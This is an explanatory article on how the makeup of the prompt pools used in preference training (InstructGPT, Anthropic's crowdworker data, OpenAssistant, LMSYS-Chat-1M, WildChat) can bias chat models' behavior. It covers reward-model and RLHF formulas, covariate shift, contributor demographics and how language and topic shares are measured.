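# How skew in the preference prompt distribution shows up in model behavior

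## How does the choice of prompts reach a model's behavior?

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people's messages. In part of that training, raters, who may be people or other models, compare two or more answers to the same message, called the prompt, and pick the best one. The developer then trains the model to give more answers like the ones they pick. Customers of OpenAI's early programming interface (its API) wrote some of these prompts, and paid crowdworkers wrote others. Later collections draw on users of free anonymous chatbots and visitors to sites where the public votes between two models.

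None of these groups is representative of the people who use chat models. Their prompts skew toward English and, depending on the collection, toward programming, role-play or sex. Chat models work better in some languages than in others, tend to refuse some harmless requests, and overuse bullet points. The skew in the prompts may explain part of this, but so may the raters' tastes and the text a model learned from before preference training.

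The preference prompt pool is the set of prompts for which raters compare responses, or on which a developer trains a model against a reward. The prompt mix is the share of each language, task and topic in a pool. Skew is a difference between the prompt mix and how people will use the model, so a pool is skewed only relative to a particular use. For example, a pool that is 80% programming prompts is badly skewed for a general assistant but hardly skewed for a coding tool.

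Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran into a mismatch of this kind. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and tried the results on prompts from API customers. Both models won fewer than 30% of comparisons against a version of GPT-3 that had learned from example answers to customers' and contractors' prompts. The public collections lean toward tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while the customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. (The example answers differed too, so the prompts can't take all the blame.)

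### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example responses and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, which became the template for much later work, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors.

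A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two or more responses, and a judgment of which response is better. For InstructGPT, most of the prompts came from customers, the models wrote the responses, and contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. They had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have guessed wrong. Bias in the finished model can therefore come from the prompts, the responses, or the judgments, and changing the prompts often changes the other two as well.

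A developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Recent pipelines add more stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia models that go through SFT, then RLHF, then reinforcement learning on instruction following, mathematics and code, where a program can check much of the work. The RLHF stage still determines much of how these models talk.

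### Where the prompts enter the formulas

The usual way to train a reward model assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. Training then minimizes

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. With a gap of 0, each response wins 50% of the time, and with a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons in $D$, so if 80% of the prompts in $D$ are about code, then 80% of the terms in the average are about code.

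The InstructGPT version of the loss also divides by the number of pairs each prompt yields, so a prompt with nine ranked responses (36 pairs) has the same weight as one with four (6 pairs).

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the chat model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

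The first part is the average score of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution of responses is from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The prompts in this formula come from $D'$, which can differ from $D$. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts from customers and contractors, while its reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts from customers only. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons. This method, known as DPO, therefore uses only one pool of prompts, $D$.

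Rafailov and colleagues also give the exact solution of the RLHF objective, and two things about it matter here:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In the exact solution, a feature that adds $w$ to the score multiplies the odds of a response with that feature by $\exp(w/\beta)$, so when $\beta$ is small, a mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model's responses. The best response distribution for one prompt also doesn't depend on how common the other prompts are. In theory, then, the mix of prompts in the reinforcement learning pool $D'$ has no effect, and skew can act only through the reward model. In practice, the mix can matter too, because one network with shared parameters serves every prompt and training stops long before it reaches the exact solution.

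### Missing coverage, unequal weight and pooling

Skew can get from these formulas into behavior by three routes. They call for different remedies, so it's worth keeping them separate.

Missing coverage is the plainest. The pool contains few or no prompts of a kind that users later send. The reward model returns a score for them anyway, but that score is an extrapolation from other prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a ceiling on the damage. Take the reward model's typical error on its own training data. In use, the gap between the tuned model's average score and its true average quality is at most that error times two factors. One factor grows as the tuned model's responses move away from those that the raters compared. The other depends on the prompts alone:

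$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\big(p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{pool}}(x)\big)^2\big]}$$

Suppose a pool holds 80% coding prompts and 20% requests for personal advice, while users will send equal numbers of each. The factor is then a mild 1.25. If advice makes up only 1% of the pool, the factor rises to about 5. If the pool has no advice prompts, the factor is infinite and there is no longer any guarantee.

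Tuning can still help with kinds of prompts that are rare or absent in the tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its tuning data. Wang and colleagues ran RLHF on a prompt pool after removing mathematics and competitive programming, and their 8-billion-parameter thinking model's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, still rose from 56.7 to 67.3. They attribute such gains to shorter, less repetitive answers.

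The same team also found that when they gave the chat model RLHF prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, the scores became unreliable and training often turned unstable or collapsed. They switched to prompts from the reward model's training data. That solves the stability problem, but any kind of prompt missing from the reward model's data is then also missing from the chat model's RLHF prompts.

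New kinds of response can cause problems even when the prompts are familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, points to styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the comparisons but that the chat model starts producing during training. More varied prompts won't necessarily fix this.

Unequal weight affects kinds of prompt that are in the pool but outnumbered. Training updates a model's parameters in small steps, each averaged over a batch of prompts, so common kinds of prompt contribute most to the updates. DPO partly offsets this. Rafailov and colleagues show that it gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly, so common prompts have less influence as the model gets them right. But this takes time, and preference training is short. Wang and colleagues got their best reward model from a single pass through the data, by which point a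 rare kind of prompt may have contributed to very few updates.

Pooling can cause problems even when every kind of prompt is well represented, because raters want different things on different prompts, but the model learns a single set of preferences and applies it everywhere. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that standard training encourages this by widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses without regard to the prompt. They split the reward into one part that depends only on the response and another that also depends on the prompt.

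Wang and colleagues may have seen pooling in practice. RLHF raised their 8-billion-parameter thinking model's score from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a model judges open-ended answers. The same model's score fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys exact constraints such as a word limit. They attribute this partly to the reward model favoring qualities people generally like, which can conflict with following an instruction exactly.

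### A worked example: formatting

In a simple invented example of pooling, heavy formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) beats plain text with probability 0.73 on coding prompts and 0.27 on personal advice. The reward model has one adjustable number, $w$, which it adds to the score of any formatted response, whatever the prompt.

The loss is then smallest when $\sigma(w)$ equals the average win rate of formatting across the pool. With 80% coding and 20% advice that average is

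$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27 = 0.638$$

and so $w = \ln(0.638/0.362) \approx +0.57$. The reward model now predicts that formatted advice wins 64% of the time. The true figure is 27%.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse. Suppose the SFT model formats 10% of its advice, which is odds of 1 to 9. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.57 multiplies the odds by nearly 290, so the tuned model formats about 97% of its advice, even though the raters disliked formatted advice by a wide margin. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figure is about 26%.

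Now keep the raters, their tastes and the model exactly as they were, and change only the mix:

| Coding share of the pool | Average win rate of formatting | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.57 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | +0.57 |
| 95% | 0.71 | +0.88 |

Balancing the prompt pool does little to fix the problem. With a weight of zero, formatting has no effect on the reward for any prompt, so programmers don't get the formatting they like and people asking for advice get whatever the SFT model happened to do. This happens because a single weight has to represent two different preferences, and changing the mix of prompts only changes whose preference goes unmet.

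### When skew should not bias a model

The problem goes away if the reward model has two separate numbers, one for coding and one for advice. The loss then splits into a coding part, with its minimum at about +0.99, and an advice part, with its minimum at about −0.99. Going from a 50/50 pool to an 80/20 pool multiplies each part by a different constant but doesn't move either minimum.

Skew still makes the weights for rarer prompts less precise. With 10,000 comparisons split 80/20 between coding and advice, the standard error is about 0.025 on the coding weight and 0.05 on the advice weight, so both estimates are precise. If only 20 of the 10,000 comparisons concern advice, the error on the advice weight grows to about 0.5. The model would probably still learn that people dislike formatted advice, but not how strongly.

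This is a case of covariate shift, which *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues) defines as a situation where the inputs follow one distribution in training and another in use, while the relation between input and output stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows how to handle it when fitting by maximum likelihood, which is also how reward models learn. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, then the ordinary unweighted fit is best given enough data. Otherwise, the best fit weights each training example by how common its input is in use relative to training.

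On each input, the true parameters give the lowest expected loss, because the excess loss of any other parameters is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true parameters are therefore also best under every mix of inputs (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*).

In the formatting example the single-weight model is misspecified, so Shimodaira's correction applies. If the pool is 80% coding and 20% advice but use is split evenly, each coding comparison gets a weight of 0.625 and each advice comparison a weight of 2.5. The fitted $w$ is then zero, which is the best single value for this use. The correction also requires knowing the use in advance and estimating how common each input is. That estimate is feasible for a handful of broad categories but much harder for free text, because estimating densities is already difficult when inputs have many dimensions, as Sugiyama and colleagues note.

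Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend the favorable half of the result to limited data. For a broad class of correctly specified models, no method beats the plain fit by more than a constant factor. Their error formula implies that, if the pool is split 80/20 and use is split 50/50, the model with two weights needs about 56% more comparisons than it would with a matched pool to reach the same accuracy. Ge and colleagues add that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified.

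If that holds for reward models, skew is mainly a concern for rare prompts. But the argument requires that the pool contain every relevant kind of prompt and that training run long enough to learn the rare ones. The contractors' judgments must also match what users want. A contractor who guesses wrongly about what an advice-seeker wanted gives the model a wrong target, and rebalancing the prompts can't correct it.

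The condition most in doubt is whether real reward models adjust their preferences to the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model scored each response under its true prompt and under substitutes. The true prompt gave the highest score 94 to 97% of the time. When a fixed reply replaced the response, the true prompt did no better than chance against randomly chosen ones. The reward model therefore does not ignore prompts entirely. But it could pass this test by recognizing that a response answers the question, which is easier than recognizing that the question calls for plain prose.

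Zhou and Li (2026) tested the harder task in *RMGAP*. They generated four responses in different styles for each prompt, then rewrote the prompt so that exactly one of the four suited it. The best of 24 reward models reached 49.27% accuracy. Current reward models therefore fall between the one-number model and the two-number model, and on style they look closer to the one-number model than the theory of well-specified models suggests.

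Using a larger reward model seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same kind of data and found that the smaller ones gave more weight to a response's style than to its overall quality. That fits the formatting example, where a model with too few parameters learned a single formatting preference for everyone. But they varied the model size and not the prompt mix, so their result can't show how much of the style bias came from the prompts. Measuring that would require training runs that differ only in their prompts.

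## Who wrote the first preference prompts?

The prompts behind the first chat models came from customers trying out OpenAI's GPT-3, paid crowdworkers in the United States, and volunteers for an open-source project. The three collections appeared in 2022 and 2023, and developers have since moved on to other sources. But all three teams surveyed some of the people involved, so we can see how each pool got its skew.

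### OpenAI's customers

Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could type a prompt and see a model's response. Ouyang and colleagues left out prompts from customers' finished products because consent was easier to get on the Playground, where a notice warned people that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Developers therefore wrote most of the prompts while trying things out, and the prompts reflect the people who used their products only insofar as the developers had those people in mind.

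For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that it had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the group toward the company's networks. The group was nonetheless large by the spring, when OpenAI reported tens of thousands of developers, most of them in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia (*GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, 2021).

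Only some of OpenAI's customers are in the pool. The 31,144 reinforcement learning prompts average about six per customer, so they came from roughly 5,200 customers. OpenAI also capped each organization at about 200 prompts (the paper gives the cap per user in one place and per organization in another), so no single customer could supply more than about 0.6% of these prompts.

An automatic language detector classified about 96% of the pool as English, but Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more because the detector made mistakes. The rest was in at least 20 other languages, including Spanish and Tibetan.

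Contractors, rather than customers, wrote the very first prompts. GPT-3 was a base model, and people seldom gave it plain instructions, so OpenAI had few to train on. It asked contractors to invent some, partly from scratch and partly from the uses people had described when they applied for access. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, many of them variations on a single template. Once a model could follow instructions, customers began to give it some, and they supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts. What people ask depends partly on what they think the model can do, so an early model's weaknesses can affect which prompts are used to train the next one.

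### A developers' pool with little code

The contractors sorted the reward model's customer prompts by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, ads, emails) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
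| Extracting information from a text | 1.9% |

Programming isn't on the list. Other categories included some code (in one sample classification prompt, the task is to identify the language a piece of code is written in), but Ouyang and colleagues describe code as a tiny minority of their tuning data.

The developers who wrote this pool had come to build products, and many of those products had nothing to do with code. OpenAI's own examples were a tool that summarizes customer feedback, a search service for help desks and publishers, and a studio that makes characters for interactive stories. Many of the developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering. By November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist, it also offered Codex, a separate model for turning plain language into code, which may have drawn some coding prompts away. You can therefore infer little about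 a pool's prompt mix from the fact that developers wrote it.

Sexual content was probably scarce too. The November announcement banned adult content and political campaigning from the API, although it's unclear how much of the InstructGPT pool dates from after the ban. Contractors marked at most 6.9% of the prompts in any labeled part of the data as sensitive, Ouyang and colleagues' term for text that is sexual, toxic, violent or political.

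### The contractors who judged

The 40 or so contractors who ranked the responses were different people from the customers. OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI, two services that supply freelance workers, and screened them partly on how often they agreed with its researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

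Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on these particular contractors. They hired a second group without the screening test, and its members preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This suggests that the result didn't depend on the screening. But the second group came from the same two suppliers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the customers themselves would have agreed.

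### Anthropic's crowdworkers

At Anthropic, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful one. The workers knew what they had meant, so they didn't have to guess as InstructGPT's contractors did. But a worker's interests and tastes enter the data together, and nobody can vary one without the other.

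The workers were US residents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with a "Master" qualification, plus some freelancers from Upwork. At one stage about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. That is 4% each on average, several times the share that OpenAI's cap allowed a whole organization. The researchers read the most prolific workers' conversations, kept the workers whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated, and later gave a group of about 30 regular high-priority work.

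They also sent these workers ideas for things to try, such as rewriting a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper article, asking questions about a long document, and asking the model whether it had a family. The researchers therefore shaped some of the prompt mix themselves.

The biggest skew in the collection was deliberate. Of roughly 162,000 comparisons, about 44,000 (27%) came from red-teaming, in which workers tried to get the model to say something harmful and then picked the *worse* response. Bai and colleagues wanted the training to cover attacks that are rare in normal use, so the skew was sensible for safety training. However, they came to think that picking the worse response had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

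It is unclear how many people took part. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists 143 users and one language for the Anthropic data in its comparison of datasets. Anthropic's demographic survey also has 143 respondents, 115 from its general workforce and 28 from its regular group. The figure of 143 users is therefore probably a count of the people who answered the survey, and the real number of participants could be higher.

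Among the 115 general workers, 82% were White, 64% had at least a college degree, and one person identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. The regular group, which mattered more for the helpfulness data, was 68% White and 71% college-educated. Both groups were split almost evenly between men and women.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant set out to give open-source developers the kind of data that companies kept private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed, in 35 languages. The volunteers wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies, and ranked one another's replies.

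English and Spanish dominate the collection, English because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of machine learning enthusiasts, and Spanish because some well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning told their followers about it. This shows how accidental a skew can be. If a popular presenter in Jakarta had promoted the project instead, the same website might have collected a lot of Indonesian.

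Kilcher and colleagues surveyed 270 contributors through the project's Discord chat channel. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. They were only about 2% of the volunteers, and people who use a project's chat channel are likely to be its keenest members. This sampling bias may matter less than usual here, because a small number of very active users wrote a large part of the data.

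The project's rules also shaped the prompts. The guidelines called for questions that reflect real-life needs and prohibited jailbreaks and requests that the assistant could only refuse. Anthropic had paid people to write those kinds of requests. Two pools of "human preferences" can therefore contain very different numbers of harmful prompts for reasons unrelated to what the public wants from a chatbot.

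Volunteers also preferred writing prompts to other tasks. They wrote so many that the site ran a lottery to decide which ones would get replies, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations contain only the opening prompt. Any measurement of the prompt mix in the full collection therefore mostly reflects prompts with no responses to compare.

### How representative were they?

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic | OpenAssistant |
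|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | API customers, some contractors | US crowdworkers | Volunteers |
| How many people | About 5,200 customers in the reinforcement learning pool | At least 143, probably | More than 13,500 |
| Languages | 96 to 99% English | English | 35, mostly English and Spanish |
| Who judged | About 40 contractors | The same crowdworkers | Other volunteers |
| Limit on heavy contributors | About 200 prompts | None reported | None reported |

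Ouyang and colleagues state that OpenAI's customers didn't represent all users of language models. A larger group isn't necessarily more representative. OpenAssistant had by far the most contributors but also the most lopsided gender balance.

Other early projects also drew on narrow groups of people. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, used only UK residents whose first language was English, and 81% of them were White. Recruiting for diversity reduces the skew but doesn't remove it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to include people from many backgrounds, but its sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and included only English speakers.

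These tables alone don't support claims about model behavior, because the surveys describe people and a model trains on prompts. Young men might ask about different things than older women do, and Kilcher and colleagues expect the data to reflect its contributors' interests. But none of the three teams broke down its prompts by who wrote them. The link is clear only for language, because people who only write English supply only English prompts.

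### What a mismatched pool cost

These projects came closest to testing whether the source of the prompts matters when OpenAI compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, the two public task collections. Against OpenAI's SFT model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. Head to head, InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%.

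Ouyang and colleagues blame the mismatch in tasks. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in the public collections, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. They add that it is hard to make public collections as varied as real users' prompts.

Their explanation is plausible, and the amount of training data wasn't the problem. They trained the FLAN and T0 models on about 900,000 examples each, while the SFT model went through 13,000 prompts 16 times. They also picked the best version of FLAN and of T0 using the reward model from the InstructGPT project, which should have favored versions that suited customers.

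InstructGPT's 78% and 79% win rates are weak evidence about prompts, though, because it had gone through RLHF and the other two models hadn't. The SFT model is a fairer comparison because it too was trained only by imitation, and it still won about 70% of the time. But OpenAI's contractors had written the SFT model's examples, and the same team judged the answers, so they may have preferred answers that sounded like their own. To isolate the effect of the prompts, someone would have had to train a model on the FLAN prompts with new answers written by the contractors.

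After RLHF on customers' prompts, the model also got worse than GPT-3 at several public tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of this decline by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training, without adding any prompts for those tasks. This suggests that the model was forgetting things it had learned in pretraining. The prompt pool's focus on customers' needs may therefore not fully explain the decline, and a better prompt mix wasn't the only possible fix.

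### Skills that the pool barely covered

InstructGPT's partial success with code and other languages suggests that a model can have skills its preference prompts didn't cover. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French. GPT-3 responded to the same request with more writing prompts.

This is weak evidence, because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. The answer about code in their example wasn't quite right, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do these tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully. The skills therefore seem to have come from pretraining, and tuning on English instructions made them easier to elicit. Controlled tests of transfer between languages can better measure how much tuning in one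 language affects behavior in others.

Anthropic has firmer evidence for code. Bai and colleagues took models they had already trained on code, ran RLHF with the crowdworkers' ordinary conversations, and found that the models scored higher on a programming benchmark. They attributed the gain to a general improvement in following instructions. Here too, the models could already program, so the result suggests that a prompt pool with little code can bring out coding ability, but doesn't show that it can create it.

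Some gaps in the prompts did seem to make the model worse. When someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few prompts rested on false premises, so the model hadn't learned to object to them. The model also hedged on simple questions, which they attribute to having told contractors to reward humility, a preference the reward model probably learned. They tested neither explanation, but if they are right, the first fault came from the prompts and the second from how responses were judged.

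The first fault would at least be easy to address, since one person who notices a gap can start filling it. For example, Anthropic suggested that its crowdworkers ask why you should add machine screws when cooking pasta, in the hope that the model would learn to say you shouldn't. Bai and colleagues don't report how well that worked.

### What came after

The supply of prompts changed quickly once chatbots were free to use. Between April and August 2023, Zheng and colleagues collected a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses on a free site that required no registration. They point out that such prompts are useful even when the original answers are poor, because a developer can have a better model answer them again. The person who wrote the prompt then no longer needs any connection to the answers or to whoever judges them.

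Developers also choose prompts more actively. OpenAI mostly used what its customers typed, though it removed duplicates and personal details and limited how many prompts came from the heaviest users. In 2025, Nvidia picked the RLHF prompts for its Nemotron-Cascade models to suit the reward model and tried leaving out whole subjects. The mix of prompts in a pool like that reflects the developers' decisions as well as the habits of the people who wrote them.

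## What do large chat logs contain?

Two free websites produced the largest open records of what people type to chatbots. Zheng and colleagues ran one and published a million of its conversations as LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran the other and describe its log, which is about the same size, in *WildChat*. Neither log includes preference comparisons, but developers can reuse the prompts.

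Zheng and colleagues state that most questions in their log concern coding and software, while Zhao and colleagues put coding at 6.7% of WildChat. The sites had different users, but the teams also used different counting methods, which alone can change a category's share severalfold.

### Two free chatbots

Visitors to Zheng and colleagues' site could chat with a single model, compare two anonymous ones, or compare two they had picked. The log mixes all three kinds of conversation. It covers 25 models, but nearly half of the conversations went to Vicuna-13B, a free chatbot, because it was the site's default. The team published regular rankings of the models to keep people coming back.

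Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and they warn that people in other professions might ask for different things. They also suspect that the log contains questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two benchmarks for language models.

From April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024, Zhao and colleagues let anyone use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the team publish their conversations. About 24% of the conversations used GPT-4. That share would probably have been higher if the team hadn't run short of money and suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023.

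Of the WildChat users' IP addresses, 21.6% were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, so the site may have been the easiest way for some users there to access it. Those users would have had different reasons for coming than a hobbyist comparing models.

The user counts for LMSYS-Chat-1M (210,479) and WildChat (204,736) are counts of IP addresses. The true number of people could be higher, because a whole office can share one address, or lower, because one person can use several. Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

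Researchers disagree about whether these logs overrepresent technical or casual use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) that people who seek out an unusual interface are more technical than most users. Anthropic describes public datasets as leaning toward "more casual use" in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Both can be right, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella study ChatGPT, while Anthropic's Claude has an unusually large share of programmers among its users.

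### Languages

Zhao and colleagues ran the same language detector over WildChat and three other collections, including ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post online. They analyzed language by turn, meaning one user message and the response to it.

| Share of turns | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
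| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| OpenAssistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 14.7% |

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat both come from free, anonymous sites that opened to the public at about the same time, but their shares of English differ by 25 percentage points. Knowing that a log comes from free chatbot users is therefore not enough to predict its mix of prompts.

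The number of languages reported for a log depends heavily on how they are detected and counted. Zheng and colleagues detected 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues found 65 in the same log, using a different detector and counting only languages that appeared in more than 100 prompts. Detectors also tend to mislabel Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella avoided this problem by recording only whether a conversation was in English (or, for Brazil, Portuguese).

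More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI counts people and Zhao and colleagues count turns, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT almost certainly contain too much English to represent a service like ChatGPT.

WildChat's share of English is closer to ChatGPT's, but its mix of other languages is different. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common non-English languages on ChatGPT, yet Spanish makes up less than 3% of WildChat. A developer who picked WildChat for its low English share would still have few Spanish prompts.

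The coverage factor from Tang, Chen and He's bound indicates how much such gaps could matter. Suppose a service's prompts have WildChat's mix of languages, and a developer trains its reward model on prompts with another pool's mix. With LMSYS-Chat-1M's mix, the factor is a mild 1.4 or so. With ShareGPT's, it is enormous, because ShareGPT has almost no Russian and the service has plenty. The calculation treats "other" as one language, so the real factors would be higher. The near-absence of some languages raises the factor more than the size of the English majority does.

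### Is most of LMSYS-Chat-1M about code?

Zheng and colleagues collected every user message from 100,000 random English conversations. They dropped messages shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. A separate model then turned each remaining message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm grouped the embeddings into 20 clusters. Finally, GPT-4 summarized the topic of the 100 messages closest to the center of each cluster.

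Five of the 20 clusters concern coding and software, and Zheng and colleagues write that these contain the majority of questions. For that to be true, the five would have to average more than 10% of the messages each, while the other 15 averaged less than 3.4%. Clusters can be that uneven, but the team's own comparison suggests a weaker claim, that coding is the most common topic without being a majority. They call their result similar to Rand Fishkin's analysis of ChatGPT sessions, which found that programming was the most common use, at 30%.

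It is therefore safer to say that coding was the biggest theme among mid-length English messages than that it made up most of the log. Even if most of those messages were about coding, that wouldn't establish its share of the whole log, because 22% of the log's turns aren't in English and the length limits exclude others. These limits could raise or lower the measured coding share, since they exclude messages containing long files of code as well as short ones like "thanks" or "another one".

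The labels also add some uncertainty. K-means puts every message in exactly one cluster, however poorly it fits, and GPT-4 labeled each cluster from only its most typical messages. A message near the edge of a cluster labeled as software might be a question about which phone to buy.

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used a classifier with fixed categories. They sampled 1,000 conversations and reported categories for the opening message of those in English:

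| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Assisting or creative writing | 61.9% |
| Analysis or explaining decisions | 13.6% |
| Coding | 6.7% |
| Factual information | 6.3% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6.1% |

Chance could move the coding figure by about 1.6 points in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap between 6.7% and the 30% or more that Zheng and colleagues seem to have found. Some of the gap is probably real, because people who come to test models have reason to ask for code they can run and check. But nobody has put both logs through the same classifier with the same unit, so it's unclear how much.

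Zhao and colleagues also tested coverage in a way that doesn't rely on categories. They trained a copy of Llama-2 7B, an open language model, on the opening prompts of each of six collections and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The score is the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $t_1$ to $t_N$ are the words and word fragments of the text and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each. If one collection contains the kinds of prompts found in another, a model trained on it should be less surprised by them, and the score should be low. Among models that hadn't trained on ShareGPT or OpenAssistant themselves, the WildChat model had the lowest scores on both.

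This suggests that WildChat covers the other pools better than they cover each other. But WildChat is more than ten times the size of ShareGPT and its prompts are much longer, so its model may have had an advantage just because it was trained on more text. The test also can't detect kinds of prompt that are missing from all six collections.

### Why the same log can give different shares

The simplest problem is choosing what to count: conversations, turns, tokens or people. An invented log has 100 conversations, 10 of them about code. Each coding conversation has eight turns, with 500 tokens of user text per turn (a token averages about three quarters of an English word). Each of the other 90 conversations has two turns of 100 tokens. Five people wrote the coding conversations, and 90 people wrote the rest, one each.

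| Unit | Coding share |
|---|---|
| User | 5% |
| Conversation | 10% |
| Turn | 31% |
| Token of user text | 69% |

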